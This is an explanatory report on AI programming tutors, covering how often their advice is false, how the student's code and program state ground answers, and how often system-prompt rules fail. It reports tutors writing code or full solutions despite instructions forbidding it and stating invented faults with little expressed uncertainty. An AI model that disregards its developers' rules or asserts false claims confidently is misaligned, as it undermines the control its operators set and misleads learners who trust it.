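# How AI programming tutors are kept to checkable answers, and how often that fails

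## What false programming advice looks like and what can be checked

An AI programming tutor is software that answers questions from people learning to program. A student pastes in code or an error message, describes the problem, and gets back an explanation or a hint. A large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, writes the reply one word at a time. In *CodeHelp*, Liffiton, Savelka and colleagues (2023) describe a tutor they ran for twelve weeks in a first-year computing and data-science course with 52 students.

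Developers steer the model mainly through the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that come before the conversation and that the student normally does not see. A guardrail is any rule or program around the model that restricts what people may ask it or what it may return. CodeHelp's main guardrail keeps it from giving students finished solutions. Grounding means basing an answer on evidence that came with the question, such as the student's code, an error message or a page of documentation.

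A hallucination is a false statement that the model presents as fact. Researchers define the term differently, which matters when comparing their figures. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, count only code that conflicts with what exists, such as code that uses an invented library, function or parameter. They exclude syntax errors, which they compare to bad grammar. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) uses the term more broadly, for fluent output that is unfaithful to its input or makes no sense. For tutoring, Qian, Cheng and colleagues, in *DeanLLM*, distinguish between feedback that conflicts with the assignment or the student's work, feedback that contradicts itself, and feedback that contradicts known facts.

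Many hallucinations in code concern names, which come from either the standard library or packages. The standard library is the set of modules and functions that come with a programming language. A package is third-party code that programmers install from a public registry such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript). Since version 3.10, Python has included a list of its standard modules. The developers' announcement, *New sys.module_names attribute in Python 3.10*, gives `asyncio` as an example of a name on the list and `numpy`, a popular package for numerical work, as an example of one that isn't. The list changes between versions. *Python standard library* counts 300 modules in Python 3.12 and 278 in 3.13. `telnetlib` was among those removed, so `import telnetlib` works for a student using 3.12 but fails for one using 3.13.

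### Five kinds of claim

Suppose a tutor gives this hint: "Your loop on line 4 stops one item early, so use `len(items)` as the limit." The hint depends on five claims, and each needs its own check.

| Claim behind the hint | What could check it |
|---|---|
| There is a function called `len()` | A lookup in a list of real names |
| `len()` returns the number of items | Documentation or a trial run |
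| The loop on line 4 stops early | Running the student's program |
| The new limit cures the fault | Running tests on the changed program |
| The student has already met `len()` | A list of what the course has taught |

Whether a function exists is the easiest thing to check, though it gets harder when the function belongs to a particular kind of object. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) separates names that exist nowhere from real methods used on the wrong object. Beginners also make the second mistake. One CodeHelp user tried to delete a letter from a string with `word.remove(character)` and got an AttributeError, because Python's lists have a `remove()` method but its strings don't. A lookup that only searched for the word "remove" somewhere in Python would miss this error.

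A tutor can also wrongly describe how a real function behaves. Miranda-Pena and colleagues cite a call to NumPy's `random.choice()` with a list of pairs as its input. The function and parameter both exist, but the parameter accepts only a one-dimensional array. The checkers they used, which read code without running it, missed the fault because their type information did not cover it. Running the call reveals it immediately. After reviewing 600 hallucinations by hand, the researchers judged that such checkers could catch at most 48.5% to 77% of them, depending on the benchmark. The code came from older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the range may be different now.

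No reference work covers claims about the student's own program. Whether line 4 stops early depends on the code and its input, so the direct check is to run the program and see where it crashes or what a variable holds. Models both miss real faults and report faults that do not exist. Mihaylova, Logacheva and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance*, sorted the 31 messages that students in a web-development course had marked as poor. In 7 cases the model, GPT-4o, had found nothing wrong although the program was failing its tests. In 4 it had named the wrong fault and missed the real one, and in 12 it had objected to code that followed the course's own examples. Students voted on very few messages, so these counts show the kinds of error but are weak evidence of how common they are. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026)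 found that models given a precise task description and a correct program often concluded that the program failed to meet the requirements.

Someone can check a proposed fix by applying it and running the tests. A pass is good evidence but not proof, since tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought of. The fix may also be for the wrong version of a tool. In another 12 cases in the web-development course, the model proposed fixes for an older version of the technology that the students were learning.

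Course fit differs from the other criteria because advice can fail it and still be true. Liffiton and colleagues describe a class practising adding up a list with a loop and a running total. A model may well suggest `sum()`, which works but skips the exercise. In their end-of-course survey, five students complained that CodeHelp used material the class had not covered. No public registry or test suite can catch this, because only the instructor knows what the course has taught.

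*A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (Heickal and Lan, 2026) shows how much the measured error rate depends on the available check. In a Python course in autumn 2025, GPT-4o mini produced two kinds of help for students whose programs had failed: a test case, consisting of an input that should break the program and the correct output, or a short hint in prose. A computer can check a test case by running it on the student's program and on a reference solution. For 66% of the test cases, the student's program failed and the reference solution passed. Both programs failed another 24%, usually a sign that the model had got the expected output wrong, and the remaining 10% exposed no fault. Prose hints can't be run, so the researchers gave 442 of them to a second model, GPT-4.1, which labelled 2.0% incorrect.

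The prose may not have been far more reliable. Hints are probably easier to get right, since a hint can stay general while a test case must specify an exact output. But the judging model may also have missed the kind of errors that running code would have exposed, and the study can't show how much of the gap comes from each.

### The "Hello World" answer

Liffiton and colleagues print a reply that CodeHelp gave to a student during their course. The student had pasted in only an exercise, which asked for a while loop that prints the letters of a string on separate lines, from last to first. CodeHelp recommended getting the string's length with `len()`, counting down from that length to 0 with `range()`, and using each number as an index to fetch a character. Its example was the string "Hello World", with a length of 11 and indices running "from 11 down to 0".

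The advice gives the right length but the wrong indices. Python numbers characters from 0, so a string of 11 characters has indices 0 to 10, and asking for index 11 raises an IndexError.

This reply would pass a check that the functions it names exist, since `len()` and `range()` are both real. The documentation's page on indexing contradicts the reply, but that only helps if a person or a program compares the page with the right sentence. The student's program can't be run as a check because the student had not supplied one. Comparing the reply with a list of taught material might flag `range()`, depending on the week, but it would not reveal the smaller oddity that the exercise asks for a while loop and `range()` normally goes with a for loop.

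The remaining check is a trial run. Typing `my_str[11]` exposes the error immediately. But the reply is in prose, so someone has to turn it into code before testing a whole program, and the result depends on how they write that code.

| Loop written from the advice | Numbers produced | Result on "Hello World" |
|---|---|---|
| `for i in range(11, 0)` | none | Prints nothing, no error |
| `for i in range(11, 0, -1)` | 11 to 1 | IndexError at the first step |
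| `for i in range(11, -1, -1)` | 11 to 0 | IndexError at the first step |
| `for i in range(10, -1, -1)` | 10 to 0 | Prints the letters correctly |

The first version prints nothing because `range()` counts upwards by default. A check for crashes alone would miss this, but a test that compares the printed output would catch it. The last version is more worrying because anyone who knows Python well is likely to write 10 without thinking, and a capable language model asked to do the translation might too. The test then passes, but the student still receives the sentence with the 11 in it.

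Liffiton and colleagues report that CodeHelp's inaccuracies were often in a particular detail of a reply whose general guidance was sound. They give no count, but this reply fits that description because the outline would work and one number is wrong.

### Why beginners are more exposed

An experienced programmer who saw the IndexError would recognize the mistake and change 11 to 10 in a few seconds. A beginner who sees the same error has to decide whether the tutor is wrong or they have misunderstood what an index is, and the second may seem much more likely.

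Professional software engineers also have automated tests and code review to catch what one person misses, as O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) point out in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*. These checks are rare outside software engineering, even among people who program for a living. In 506 accounts from researchers who write code, about 53% mentioned running the AI's code, 2.8% an automated test and 2.0% a review by someone else. Experience made little difference to which checks people reported, but less experienced respondents had more confidence in the tool than in themselves. This reversed at about four years of programming, because self-confidence rose with experience while confidence in the tool stayed about the same. Half of the respondents had been programming for six years or more, so first-year students presumably trust the tool considerably more than themselves.

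The limited evidence on students points the same way. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) cites a survey of students in the United States and India by Amoozadeh and colleagues, in which those early in their degree trusted AI assistants more than those further on. In a study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, discussed in the CodeHelp paper, novices submitted AI-generated code unchanged 49% of the time. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) adds that students have little incentive to inspect the code because current models solve many introductory exercises correctly. If that is right, better models will not necessarily protect beginners, because students will get out of the habit of looking for errors as errors become rarer.

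Even a correct warning is less useful to a novice. Heickal and Lan found that students who received valid test cases did not need fewer further attempts. They suspect that beginners lack the debugging skills to use a counterexample.

### Withholding the solution and telling the truth

Liffiton and colleagues print the "Hello World" reply to show CodeHelp helping a student without writing any code, and it does that. The tutor withholds solutions, even correct ones, so that students do the work themselves. Avoiding false statements is a separate aim, and it applies whether or not a reply contains a solution.

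CodeHelp's reply to the student with the `remove()` error is nearly the reverse. It correctly explains that strings have no such method, recommends `replace()`, and gives the right result for an example. It also writes out `word.replace(character, '')`, the one expression the student's function needed.

The developers set four goals for CodeHelp's replies: to explain and guide, never to include a complete solution, to ask for missing information, and to answer only questions relevant to the course. Accuracy was not one of the goals. The developers built the tool because they were worried about over-reliance. To deal with errors, they counted on improving models and on a notice above every reply: "Remember: It will not always be correct!"

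A tutor can do well on teaching value and less well on factuality, or the reverse. Qian and colleagues scored feedback from ten models on each separately. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini scored highest for teaching value, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 scored highest for factuality. The exact order deserves little weight because a language model did the scoring. Its chance-corrected agreement with human labels on hallucinations was 0.36, where 1 is perfect, compared with an average of 0.70 for the human coders.

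The two aims are easy to confuse because developers enforce them by the same means: a line in the system prompt, a program that scans the reply, or a second model that reads or rewrites it. CodeHelp, for example, uses a sequence of prompts to keep code out of its replies. These methods work much better for withholding code than for ensuring accuracy. A very simple program can find a block of code by the markers around it, but choosing between "from 11 down to 0" and "from 10 down to 0" requires knowing how Python behaves. Withholding code can also make accuracy harder to check, since it leaves a checker nothing to run.

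## Giving the model the student's code, error message and program state

In the "Hello World" example, CodeHelp's model had only the exercise to work from. Developers can do better by giving the model the student's source code, the error message and the number of the line it points to. If the program failed while running, they can add the program state, which consists of the call stack (the list of functions that had started but not finished) and the values of the variables at that moment.

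Whether there is program state to send depends on the kind of error. A compile-time error means that the compiler couldn't translate the source code into a form the computer can run, for instance because of a missing semicolon. The program hasn't run yet, so it has no state. A run-time error stops a program partway through, so there is state to send if some tool records it.

### From a crash to an explanation

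*dcc --help* (Taylor, Renzella and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool at the University of New South Wales that automatically gathers the student's code, error message and program state. The tool extends the Debugging C Compiler (DCC), which the university offers to beginners learning C, a language that does very little checking while a program runs.

One example is a short program that sets up an array (a numbered row of values) with ten places, uses a loop to fill it, and prints the first value, `numbers[0]`. The loop starts at 1, so place 0 never gets a value. When compiled with GCC, an ordinary compiler, the program prints 0 and finishes without reporting a problem. DCC adds checking tools to the programs it produces, and its version stops with a message about an uninitialized variable, one that has no value yet. The message points to line 6, the print statement, and shows that the array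 has no value in place 0 and the numbers 1 to 9 in the remaining places.

If the student now types `dcc --help`, four things happen:

1. The tool retrieves the error that has just occurred.
2. It assembles a prompt that the student doesn't see. The prompt contains the source code, DCC's error message, the line number and, for run-time errors only, the variables' values. Instructions at the beginning and end tell the model to act as a tutor and not to write code.
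3. It sends the prompt to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model.
4. It prints the model's explanation in the student's terminal, below a warning that it may be wrong.

For the array program, the model correctly explained that `numbers[0]` had no value when the program tried to print it. It then suggested adding the line `numbers[0] = 0;` before the print statement, although it had been told not to write code. This removes the error, but it's probably not the advice the student needed. An array with only its first value missing is a strong sign that the loop should have started at 0. The explanation doesn't mention the loop, even though the model's input contained everything it needed to find this better fix. Both fixes make the program print 0, so testing the output wouldn't distinguish them.

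The university later added DCC Sidekick, which opens a web page where students can ask follow-up questions. The compiler still assembles the first prompt, whereas CodeHelp relies on students to paste in their code and error message and asks them for anything missing. Renzella, Vassar and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling CS1 Support with Compiler-Integrated Conversational AI*, report that 959 students opened 11,222 sessions in seven weeks. Students went beyond the first explanation in 35% of sessions about run-time errors and 23% of sessions about compile-time errors. Perhaps the first explanations of run-time errors were less satisfactory, though harder errors would lead to more questions anyway. The researchers measured use and didn't rate the answers for accuracy.

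### How often the explanations were wrong

In ten weeks, 2,565 students used the original tool, `dcc --help`, over 64,000 times. Taylor and colleagues randomly selected 400 of its explanations, half about compile-time errors and half about run-time errors. Four reviewers with experience of teaching beginners then rated them against the student's code and DCC's error message.

| Share of explanations with this property | Compile-time | Run-time |
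|---|---|---|
| Concept is correct | 90% | 75% |
| Guidance would solve the problem | 93% | 66% |
| No inaccuracy anywhere | 78% | 53% |
| No critical information missing | 72% | 39% |
| Contains unwanted code | 48% | 49% |

The even split overstates how often the tool's explanations were inaccurate in use, because students asked about compile-time errors far more often (49,866 times) than run-time errors (14,253 times). If 22% of the compile-time explanations and 47% of the run-time explanations contained an inaccuracy, about 17,700 explanations were inaccurate, or roughly 28% of the total. Run-time errors account for 22% of the uses and 38% of the inaccurate explanations.

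The 28% is a rough estimate. With samples of 200, chance alone could move it by about five percentage points either way. The reviewers also agreed only moderately on what counted as an inaccuracy, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.45.

Many of the inaccurate explanations still gave advice that worked. For compile-time errors, 22% of explanations contained an inaccuracy but only 7% gave guidance that wouldn't work, so at least 15% contained an inaccuracy and still led to a solution. With the same weighting as before, about 13% of all explanations would have failed to solve the student's problem.

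### Why run-time errors are harder

Taylor and colleagues attribute the gap between the two kinds of error to context. To explain a run-time error, the model has to account for the program's state, and it sometimes identified the wrong line as the cause. The prompt did include the values at the moment of failure, but not how the program had arrived at them.

*On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) describes three steps between a fault and a visible failure. The faulty line runs, it corrupts some value, and that value reaches the output. A crash usually comes at the second step, fairly close to the fault. A wrong answer appears only at the third, and the failing test points to the same place wherever the fault is. The array program falls somewhere in between, because DCC stopped it at line 6, three lines after the loop had gone wrong.

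They express the difference in bits. If the fault is equally likely to be on any of *n* lines, locating it takes log₂(*n*) bits of information, which is 5 bits for 32 lines. A bare verdict of pass or fail supplies at most 1 bit. The program's output supplies at least as much as the verdict, and a trace, which records the values at every step, supplies at least as much as the output:

I(L; verdict) ≤ I(L; output) ≤ I(L; trace)

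Here I(L; x) is the average number of bits that x reveals about the faulty line L. DCC's list of values records a single moment of such a trace, so it can't reveal more about L than the whole trace does.

Without the trace, the model has to work out the missing values itself. If it gets each step of a program right 98% of the time, its chance of getting 50 steps in a row right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, as this calculation assumes, but it shows why a model can get a short loop wrong even when it can explain every line correctly.

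Giving the model the whole trace helps only modestly. Adnan and Kuhn took programs that four Qwen2.5 models, now about two years old, had failed to repair in five attempts. They added the values from a failing run to the code as comments and let the models try again. On a set of practical programming tasks, this repaired 299 of 1,014 programs, compared with 227 when the models started over the same number of times without the trace. (The paper's abstract gives a slightly lower repair rate than these counts imply.) On competition-style problems, the trace led to 22 repairs out of 449 and starting over led to 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

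Their explanation is that a trace helps with slips, such as a wrong condition. If the student has misread the task or chosen the wrong method, the trace accurately records a program doing the wrong thing. Longer traces can also distract the model. On the practical tasks, a trace of one failing test led to more repairs than traces of all the failing tests. They also cite an earlier experiment in which traces beat simpher prompts in only two of six configurations. That experiment appears to be from *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs* (2025), whose test material included nearly 2,000 faulty student programs.

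### Programs that run and give the wrong answer

`dcc --help` can only explain an error that DCC has detected. If a student's program runs to the end and prints the wrong number, there is no error message and no moment of failure to record. The prompt also omits the assignment, so the model may be unable to work out the correct number.

Many beginners' questions are about these failures. In *Exploring the Responses of Large Language Models to Beginner Programmers' Help Requests*, Hellas, Koutcheme and colleagues (2023) studied 150 requests from an online course at Aalto University in Finland, each from a student whose program had failed the automated tests. A teacher on the course found logic errors in 108 of the programs and syntax errors in 12.

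The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the assignment, the student's code, any substantial starter code, and a standard question asking how to fix the program. They left out the students' own messages, which generally revealed little except that the student was stuck. They also left out the model solution, because including it made GPT-3.5 more likely to repeat it to the student. The input contained no test results or program state.

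GPT-3.5 found at least one real fault in 123 of the 150 programs (82%) and every fault in 82 (55%). In 72 (48%), it reported a fault that wasn't there. The paper's abstract gives better figures (90%, 57% and 40%), but these come from a preliminary subset of 30 requests.

So 27 students would have received an answer that missed every real fault in their program. Many others would have had to tell real faults from invented ones, and the wording would have given them little help, because fewer than ten replies expressed any uncertainty. The share of replies with invented issues ranged from one in ten to nine in ten, depending on the exercise. In one of the two worst exercises, students only had to read in two numbers and print the difference. These rates are rough because each exercise had only ten replies, but a course with other exercises could easily get a figure far from 48%.

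One student had written a loop to print a list in reverse, starting from the list's length instead of one less. CodeHelp made the same mistake in its "Hello World" reply, but here GPT-3.5 caught it. Although GPT-3.5 had the full text of the program, its reply also included advice to remove an extra closing brace at the end of the code, where there was none. A compiler would have exposed this mistake at once, but nobody ran one.

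Models can often work out the assignment from the code. In *Howzat?*, Brown, Weill-Tessier and colleagues (2024) asked 44 Java teachers to compare hints for stuck students, all written without a description of the task. With a carefully designed prompt, GPT-4's hints ranked above those of experienced human teachers. This is encouraging for tools that see only code, but the teachers were comparing hints with each other, so a highly ranked hint could still be wrong.

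### What newer models change

The figures for `dcc --help` and for Hellas and colleagues' requests both come from GPT-3.5 and are now out of date. A tutor built in late 2026 is unlikely to invent a fault in half the programs it is given.

*Narrowing the Gap* (Lee Solano, Koutcheme and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a repeat and uses the same tool. Experienced teaching staff rated explanations of 100 errors from the logs of `dcc --help`, half compile-time and half run-time, without knowing which model had written each explanation. They judged 86% of the tool's original explanations correct, against 92% of new ones from GPT-4.1. The share with no incorrect or irrelevant information rose from 71% to 90%. The new prompt asked for a few short sentences, which may account for some of the improvement, because a shorter answer has less room for mistakes. Even with the code, error message,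 call stack and variables, GPT-4.1 included incorrect or irrelevant information in one explanation in ten.

Small studies of other tutors found similar results. In *Partnering with AI* (2025), teachers rated 55 of 60 pieces of programming feedback correct and the other 5 partially correct. In Heickal and Lan's Python course, the judging model marked only a few hints as incorrect, and those hints placed the error in the wrong part of the student's program.

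Models have also become much better at reading the evidence they get. *HalluWorld* (2026) includes 529 questions about recorded terminal sessions that require the model to reconcile commands, their output and snapshots of the files. GPT-4o mini answered 48.2% correctly, GPT-4o 61.6%, o3 89.8% and GPT-5.5 94.1%. The two weakest models wrote the feedback in the 2026 classroom studies by Heickal and Lan and by Mihaylova and colleagues, so even recent classroom results probably understate what a current model can do with a student's code.

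The strongest evidence comes from *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock and colleagues, 2026), which tested three recent models on 610 single-line faults planted in short Python programs. In the October 2026 tests, the models had to find each fault from the code and the task description alone. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found 99.9%, the smaller Qwen 3.8 found 98.8% and GPT-6 Luna found 98.2%. Off-by-one faults were among the hardest, but Luna still found 96.4% of them.

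The researchers then rewrote the programs to make them harder to read without changing what they did. This lowered Luna to 96.7% and Qwen to 97.9%. Telling the models to run the program and inspect its variables brought Luna back up to 98.8% and Qwen to 99.2%, but Luna had to process 27 times as much text and Qwen 15 times as much. Sol stayed at 99.9% either way.

The programs with planted faults had a median length of 8 to 19 lines, depending on difficulty, which is about the size of a beginner's exercise. In programs this short, the best models can infer most of the state from the code alone. Recorded values should still matter when a failure depends on something outside the code, such as what the user typed or what a file contained.

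The prompt told the models that each program contained exactly one fault, so the experiment did not test whether they would report a second, imaginary fault or decide that a program was fine, the kind of error that would worry a teacher most. Real students' programs can have more than one fault. Hellas and colleagues counted 275 in the 150 programs they studied.

The models made few mistakes, but these are a little worrying because beginners write a lot of clumsy but correct code. Some of the rewritten programs contained code like this, in the form of conditions with two negations that cancel out. In about 70% of their new errors on those programs, Luna and Qwen identified such a condition as the fault, although these conditions made up only 4% to 8% of the lines. The models in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* also often rejected correct programs.

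Longer answers also give a model more chances to be wrong. In *RubberDuckBench* (2026), coding assistants answered 15 questions, and graders marked down false statements about the project or its libraries. On average, 58.3% of a model's answers contained at least one false statement. Grok 4 did best, with false statements in 6 of its 15 answers, while o3, one of the best models overall, had them in 10. The test covered 2025 models and very few questions, and professional projects are harder than homework. But a tutor's explanation also contains several statements, and a model that can name the faulty line nearly every time may still get another statement wrong.

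### When the correct answer is in the input

A developer could also give the model the right answer. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) tested this in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, in a statistics course at the University of Munich. Seventy students took a mock exam of 38 tasks on a platform that sent GPT-4 each task, the correct answer, the marking scheme and the student's answer. Of the 2,389 pieces of feedback, 167 (6.99%) contained an error. The researchers counted as an error anything that might confuse a first-term student, including a wrong word, so the rate of seriously false statements was lower.

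The average combines two very different error rates. Errors appeared in 11% of the feedback on wrong answers, where the student needed an explanation, compared with 2.6% of the feedback on right answers.

Two tasks accounted for 64 of the 167 errors, and in both the model had the correct information but misused it. In one, the exam introduced a new table partway through a series of questions, and GPT-4 kept reading values from the old one. In the other, a variable recorded whether a household had children (1 for yes, 0 for no), and GPT-4 treated it as the number of children.

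A programming tutor could make the same mistakes by relying on an earlier version of a student's file, or by treating a variable that holds a position in a list as the item itself. Adding more material to the input wouldn't prevent either mistake, and including an out-of-date file would make the first more likely.

Some of GPT-4's errors came from the correct answer it was given. The sample solution to one question gave an amount as "30 cents", and GPT-4 told ten students who had written 0.3021 euros that they were wrong. For another task, it copied the formula from the solution but then explained a different, equally valid method, so the explanation didn't match the formula. A reference program could cause similar errors in a programming course, since there are usually several correct ways to write a loop and the reference shows only one.

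Evidence helps most with plain facts about what happened. If the input includes the error message, the line and the values, the model doesn't have to guess where the program stopped or what a variable contained, and a developer can check those parts of its answer against the record. The model still has to infer which earlier line was responsible, what the student was trying to do, and whether anything else is wrong. Newer models are much better at finding the responsible line, at least in short programs. How well a model can infer the student's intent depends partly on the student, and the recent measurements provide little evidence about how well models find other problems.

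The model also has to rely on memory for anything that the program uses but doesn't define. In one example from *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025), Claude 4 Sonnet had the complete code of a short program and still predicted the wrong output, because it misjudged how Python's `split()` divides a string. A student's file wouldn't explain how `split()` works, so the model would have needed to retrieve the documentation or run the code.

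## Instructions in the system prompt and how often they are ignored

The model receives the student's code and error message, along with the developer's rules for answering, written as ordinary sentences in the system prompt. A typical rule might call for a short explanation, without code, that uses only functions the students have already seen in class.

Such rules sometimes fail because of the way a model writes. At each step it assigns a probability to every word that could come next, picks one, and repeats. (Strictly speaking, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its words:

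P(reply | rules, question) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here pᵢ is the probability of word i, given the rules, the question and all the words before it. Adding "do not write code" to the rules makes the words that usually introduce a code block less likely, but it doesn't make any reply impossible. A developer who wants to rule something out needs a program that checks the reply before the student sees it.

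Every rule has a failure rate, and in a busy course even a low rate produces failures. *Patterns of Student Help-Seeking When Using a Large Language Model-Powered Programming Assistant* (Sheese, Liffiton and colleagues, 2023) reports 2,591 questions from 49 CodeHelp users in one term. A rule that failed on 2% of those questions would have failed about 52 times. Of the questions, 509 were nearly the same as the student's previous one, probably because the student hoped for a different answer. The model generates a new reply to each repeat, with much the same probabilities as before, so every rule has another chance to fail.

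Four kinds of rule are typical for a tutor:

| Rule | What it should reduce | What would reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss only the student's code | Invented issues and digressions | Comparing each remark with the code |
| Use only the standard library, or only taught functions | Missing packages and untaught material | Comparing names with a list |
| Say when you are unsure | Confident false statements | Knowing which statements are false |
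| Do not write the solution | Copying | Looking for blocks of code |

Most of the classroom figures concern the last rule, because a program can count code blocks in millions of replies. That rule has little to do with whether the tutor's advice is correct, but the figures give some idea of how far a developer can rely on an instruction in a prompt.

### CodeHelp's three prompts

Liffiton and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 could not consistently meet all of CodeHelp's goals with a single prompt. They say this is because models can follow only so many instructions of a certain complexity at once, and because the models of the time had a strong bias towards writing complete solutions. Hellas and colleagues had seen the same bias in GPT-3.5, which included source code in 99% of its replies to their help requests.

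CodeHelp therefore spreads the work over three prompts:

1. The student fills in a form with separate fields for the programming language, the code, the error message and the question.
2. The first prompt asks a model whether the request contains enough information. The model has to state its reasoning or summarize the request before it gives a verdict, which tends to make the verdict more accurate.
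3. At the same time, the main prompt produces two drafts of an answer. A program checks both for code blocks and for words in the instructor's "avoid set", a list of forbidden keywords, and keeps the better draft.
4. If that draft still contains a code block, a third prompt asks a model to rewrite it without the code.

When the first check finds something missing, CodeHelp shows the student a request for clarification and, below it, an answer labelled as an attempt. The developers included the answer because the check can be wrong and they didn't want students to get stuck answering one request after another.

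The main prompt forbids or discourages code five times, counting a sentence that CodeHelp adds to the end of the student's question. The model often included code anyway, so a third prompt has the draft rewritten without it. Deleting the code would have been easier, but the remaining text might then refer to a missing example. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which wrote the drafts, couldn't rewrite them reliably, so the developers used an older, more expensive model, which succeeded in nearly all cases. They don't report whether the rewriting introduced mistakes, but it could have, for example by changing a 10 to an 11 when describing a loop in words.

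The model broke another of the main prompt's rules, which was to return an error if a student's input was an instruction or command. The "Hello World" request began with "Write a while loop", and the model answered it with an outline of the solution. The outline was probably more useful to the student than an error message would have been.

Writing two drafts helps less than it would if the drafts failed independently. If a model breaks a rule in a fraction p of its drafts, two independent drafts would both break it with probability p², so a failure rate of 20% would fall to 4%. But both drafts answer the same question, so their failures may not be independent. If one question in five leads the model to suggest `sum()` every time, and the other four never do, the failure rate is 20% with either one draft or two. The real improvement should lie somewhere between these two cases, but the paper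 doesn't measure it.

Ignored instructions matter more for the avoid set, the instructor's list of forbidden keywords, than for code, because CodeHelp has no third prompt for those keywords. If both drafts mention `sum()`, the student will see it. The instructor also has to list each forbidden keyword, which means predicting what the model will suggest or noticing it afterwards. Liffiton and colleagues advise instructors to sample the replies during each part of a course and add keywords as problems appear.

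The developers added the avoid set partway through the term, so some of the survey complaints about untaught material, which came from five of 45 students, may describe CodeHelp before the avoid set existed. The instructor, who was also one of the researchers, thought it had largely solved the problem, but there is no count of violations before and after the change.

The printed prompts do not tell the model to admit uncertainty, and the program that scores the drafts checks only for code and keywords, not accuracy. A draft with a false explanation in prose would therefore score above one with a correct block of code.

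CodeHelp also prevents students from asking follow-up questions. The developers thought a model was more likely to give wrong or off-topic answers as a conversation went on, so they made each request independent.

### Code blocks from the CS50 Duck

Harvard's introductory computer-science course, CS50, has a chatbot called the CS50 Duck that allows conversations. By November 2024, about 211,000 people had used it, most of them through the free online version of the course. Its system prompt contains an instruction to avoid giving direct solutions to homework.

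Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving AI in CS50*, searched about 10 million of the Duck's messages for the markers that open a code block. They found a code block in about 2.1 million replies (22%), and 48% of conversations had at least one.

These two figures imply that the code blocks were clustered in certain conversations. The average conversation had about 7.5 replies. If each reply had an independent 22% chance of containing code, about 84% of conversations of that length would have contained some (1 − 0.78^7.5). Conversations that did contain code had an average of 3.4 replies with it. Uneven lengths explain part of the difference, since many short conversations would lower the 84%. Some students may also have repeatedly asked questions that called for code. Under the formula above, the model also continues from any code block it has already written, which may make another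 one more likely.

A code block does not always break the rule, since it may show how a `for` loop looks in general or repeat the student's own line to point out a mistake. The count can also miss violations, because a model can give away a solution in a sentence. So the 22% figure measures how often the Duck wrote code and is only a rough guide to how often it gave away answers. Still, the researchers think many of the blocks went too far. The phrase "here's an", followed by something like "example", appeared 1.9 million times, and they found that the text after "here's a basic example" was often the full answer.

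The rate also depended on the model:

| Model | Replies with a code block | Conversations with a code block |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 56% |

The newer model wrote more code, which the researchers hadn't expected. The two models were used at different times, so differences in students and assignments may explain some of the increase. Still, a developer who has tested a system prompt on one model can't assume the next model will follow it as well. `dcc --help`, which used GPT-3.5, did worse than either, with unwanted code in about half of its explanations.

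Liu and colleagues call the problem "instruction dilution", where a model neglects some of its instructions when the system prompt is long and complicated. The Duck's prompt was detailed and nearly 1,000 tokens long. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly, for instance by shortening the prompt and counting code blocks again.

The team did test whether teaching staff preferred other versions to the original. The first alternative added instructions to ask leading questions instead of diagnosing errors. Twenty-nine teaching fellows compared the two versions on 50 real student questions. For requests to write code, they preferred the new version in 54% of comparisons and the original in 41%, but for debugging they preferred the original by 53% to 46%. Staff preferred each of two later versions to the original about 60% of the time. One had four sample conversations in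 its system prompt, and the other was a model that the team had trained further on 50 sample conversations.

The version with sample conversations seems to count against the idea of instruction dilution, because its prompt was longer than the original. Perhaps a model can follow an example more easily than a rule. But the staff were choosing the better tutor, and the researchers don't report how often the new versions wrote code, so the results are inconclusive.

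### Many rules at once

More rules can lead to more failures in two ways. First, if a model follows each of k rules independently with probability p, it follows all of them with probability pᵏ. The same arithmetic applies to a model tracing a program step by step. Second, p itself could fall as k rises, and only this effect should be called dilution.

Gunnu, Guttula and Patel (2025), in *CIFE*, tested 14 models on 1,000 Python tasks with an average of seven rules each, such as a required module or a way of handling bad input. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, judged whether the code followed them. The figures for the two best models come fairly close to what the arithmetic predicts:

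| Model | Average share of rules followed | All seven followed, predicted (p⁷) | All followed, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.4% | 57.5% | 65.6% |
| o3-mini | 96.7% | 79.1% | 84.0% |

Both did slightly better than predicted, probably because failures cluster in the harder tasks. GPT-4o followed 92% of its rules, but about a third of its programs broke at least one. If failures were independent, a model would need to follow each rule 99.3% of the time to follow all seven 95% of the time.

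Testing for dilution requires giving the same model the same kind of task with a growing number of rules. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this with rules about data structures, such as using a binary search tree or keeping a list under 100 elements. GPT-4o succeeded 54.5% of the time when given one rule, but when given four, it followed all of them in only 18.8% of tasks. The average share of rules it followed also fell, from 54.5% to 42.4%, and the other four models declined too. This is consistent with dilution, though the rules added later may simply have been harder.

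The success rate for a single rule is low, but these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones should do better. The more useful finding for a developer is probably that models followed the rules more often when the researchers told them which rule they had broken and let them try again. Across all the kinds of rule in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate rose from 63.0% to 71.2% after one round of this and to 83.4% after four. GPT-4o's rose from 62.1% to 78.6%. CodeHelp's third prompt works on the same principle, but it allows only one round and covers only code.

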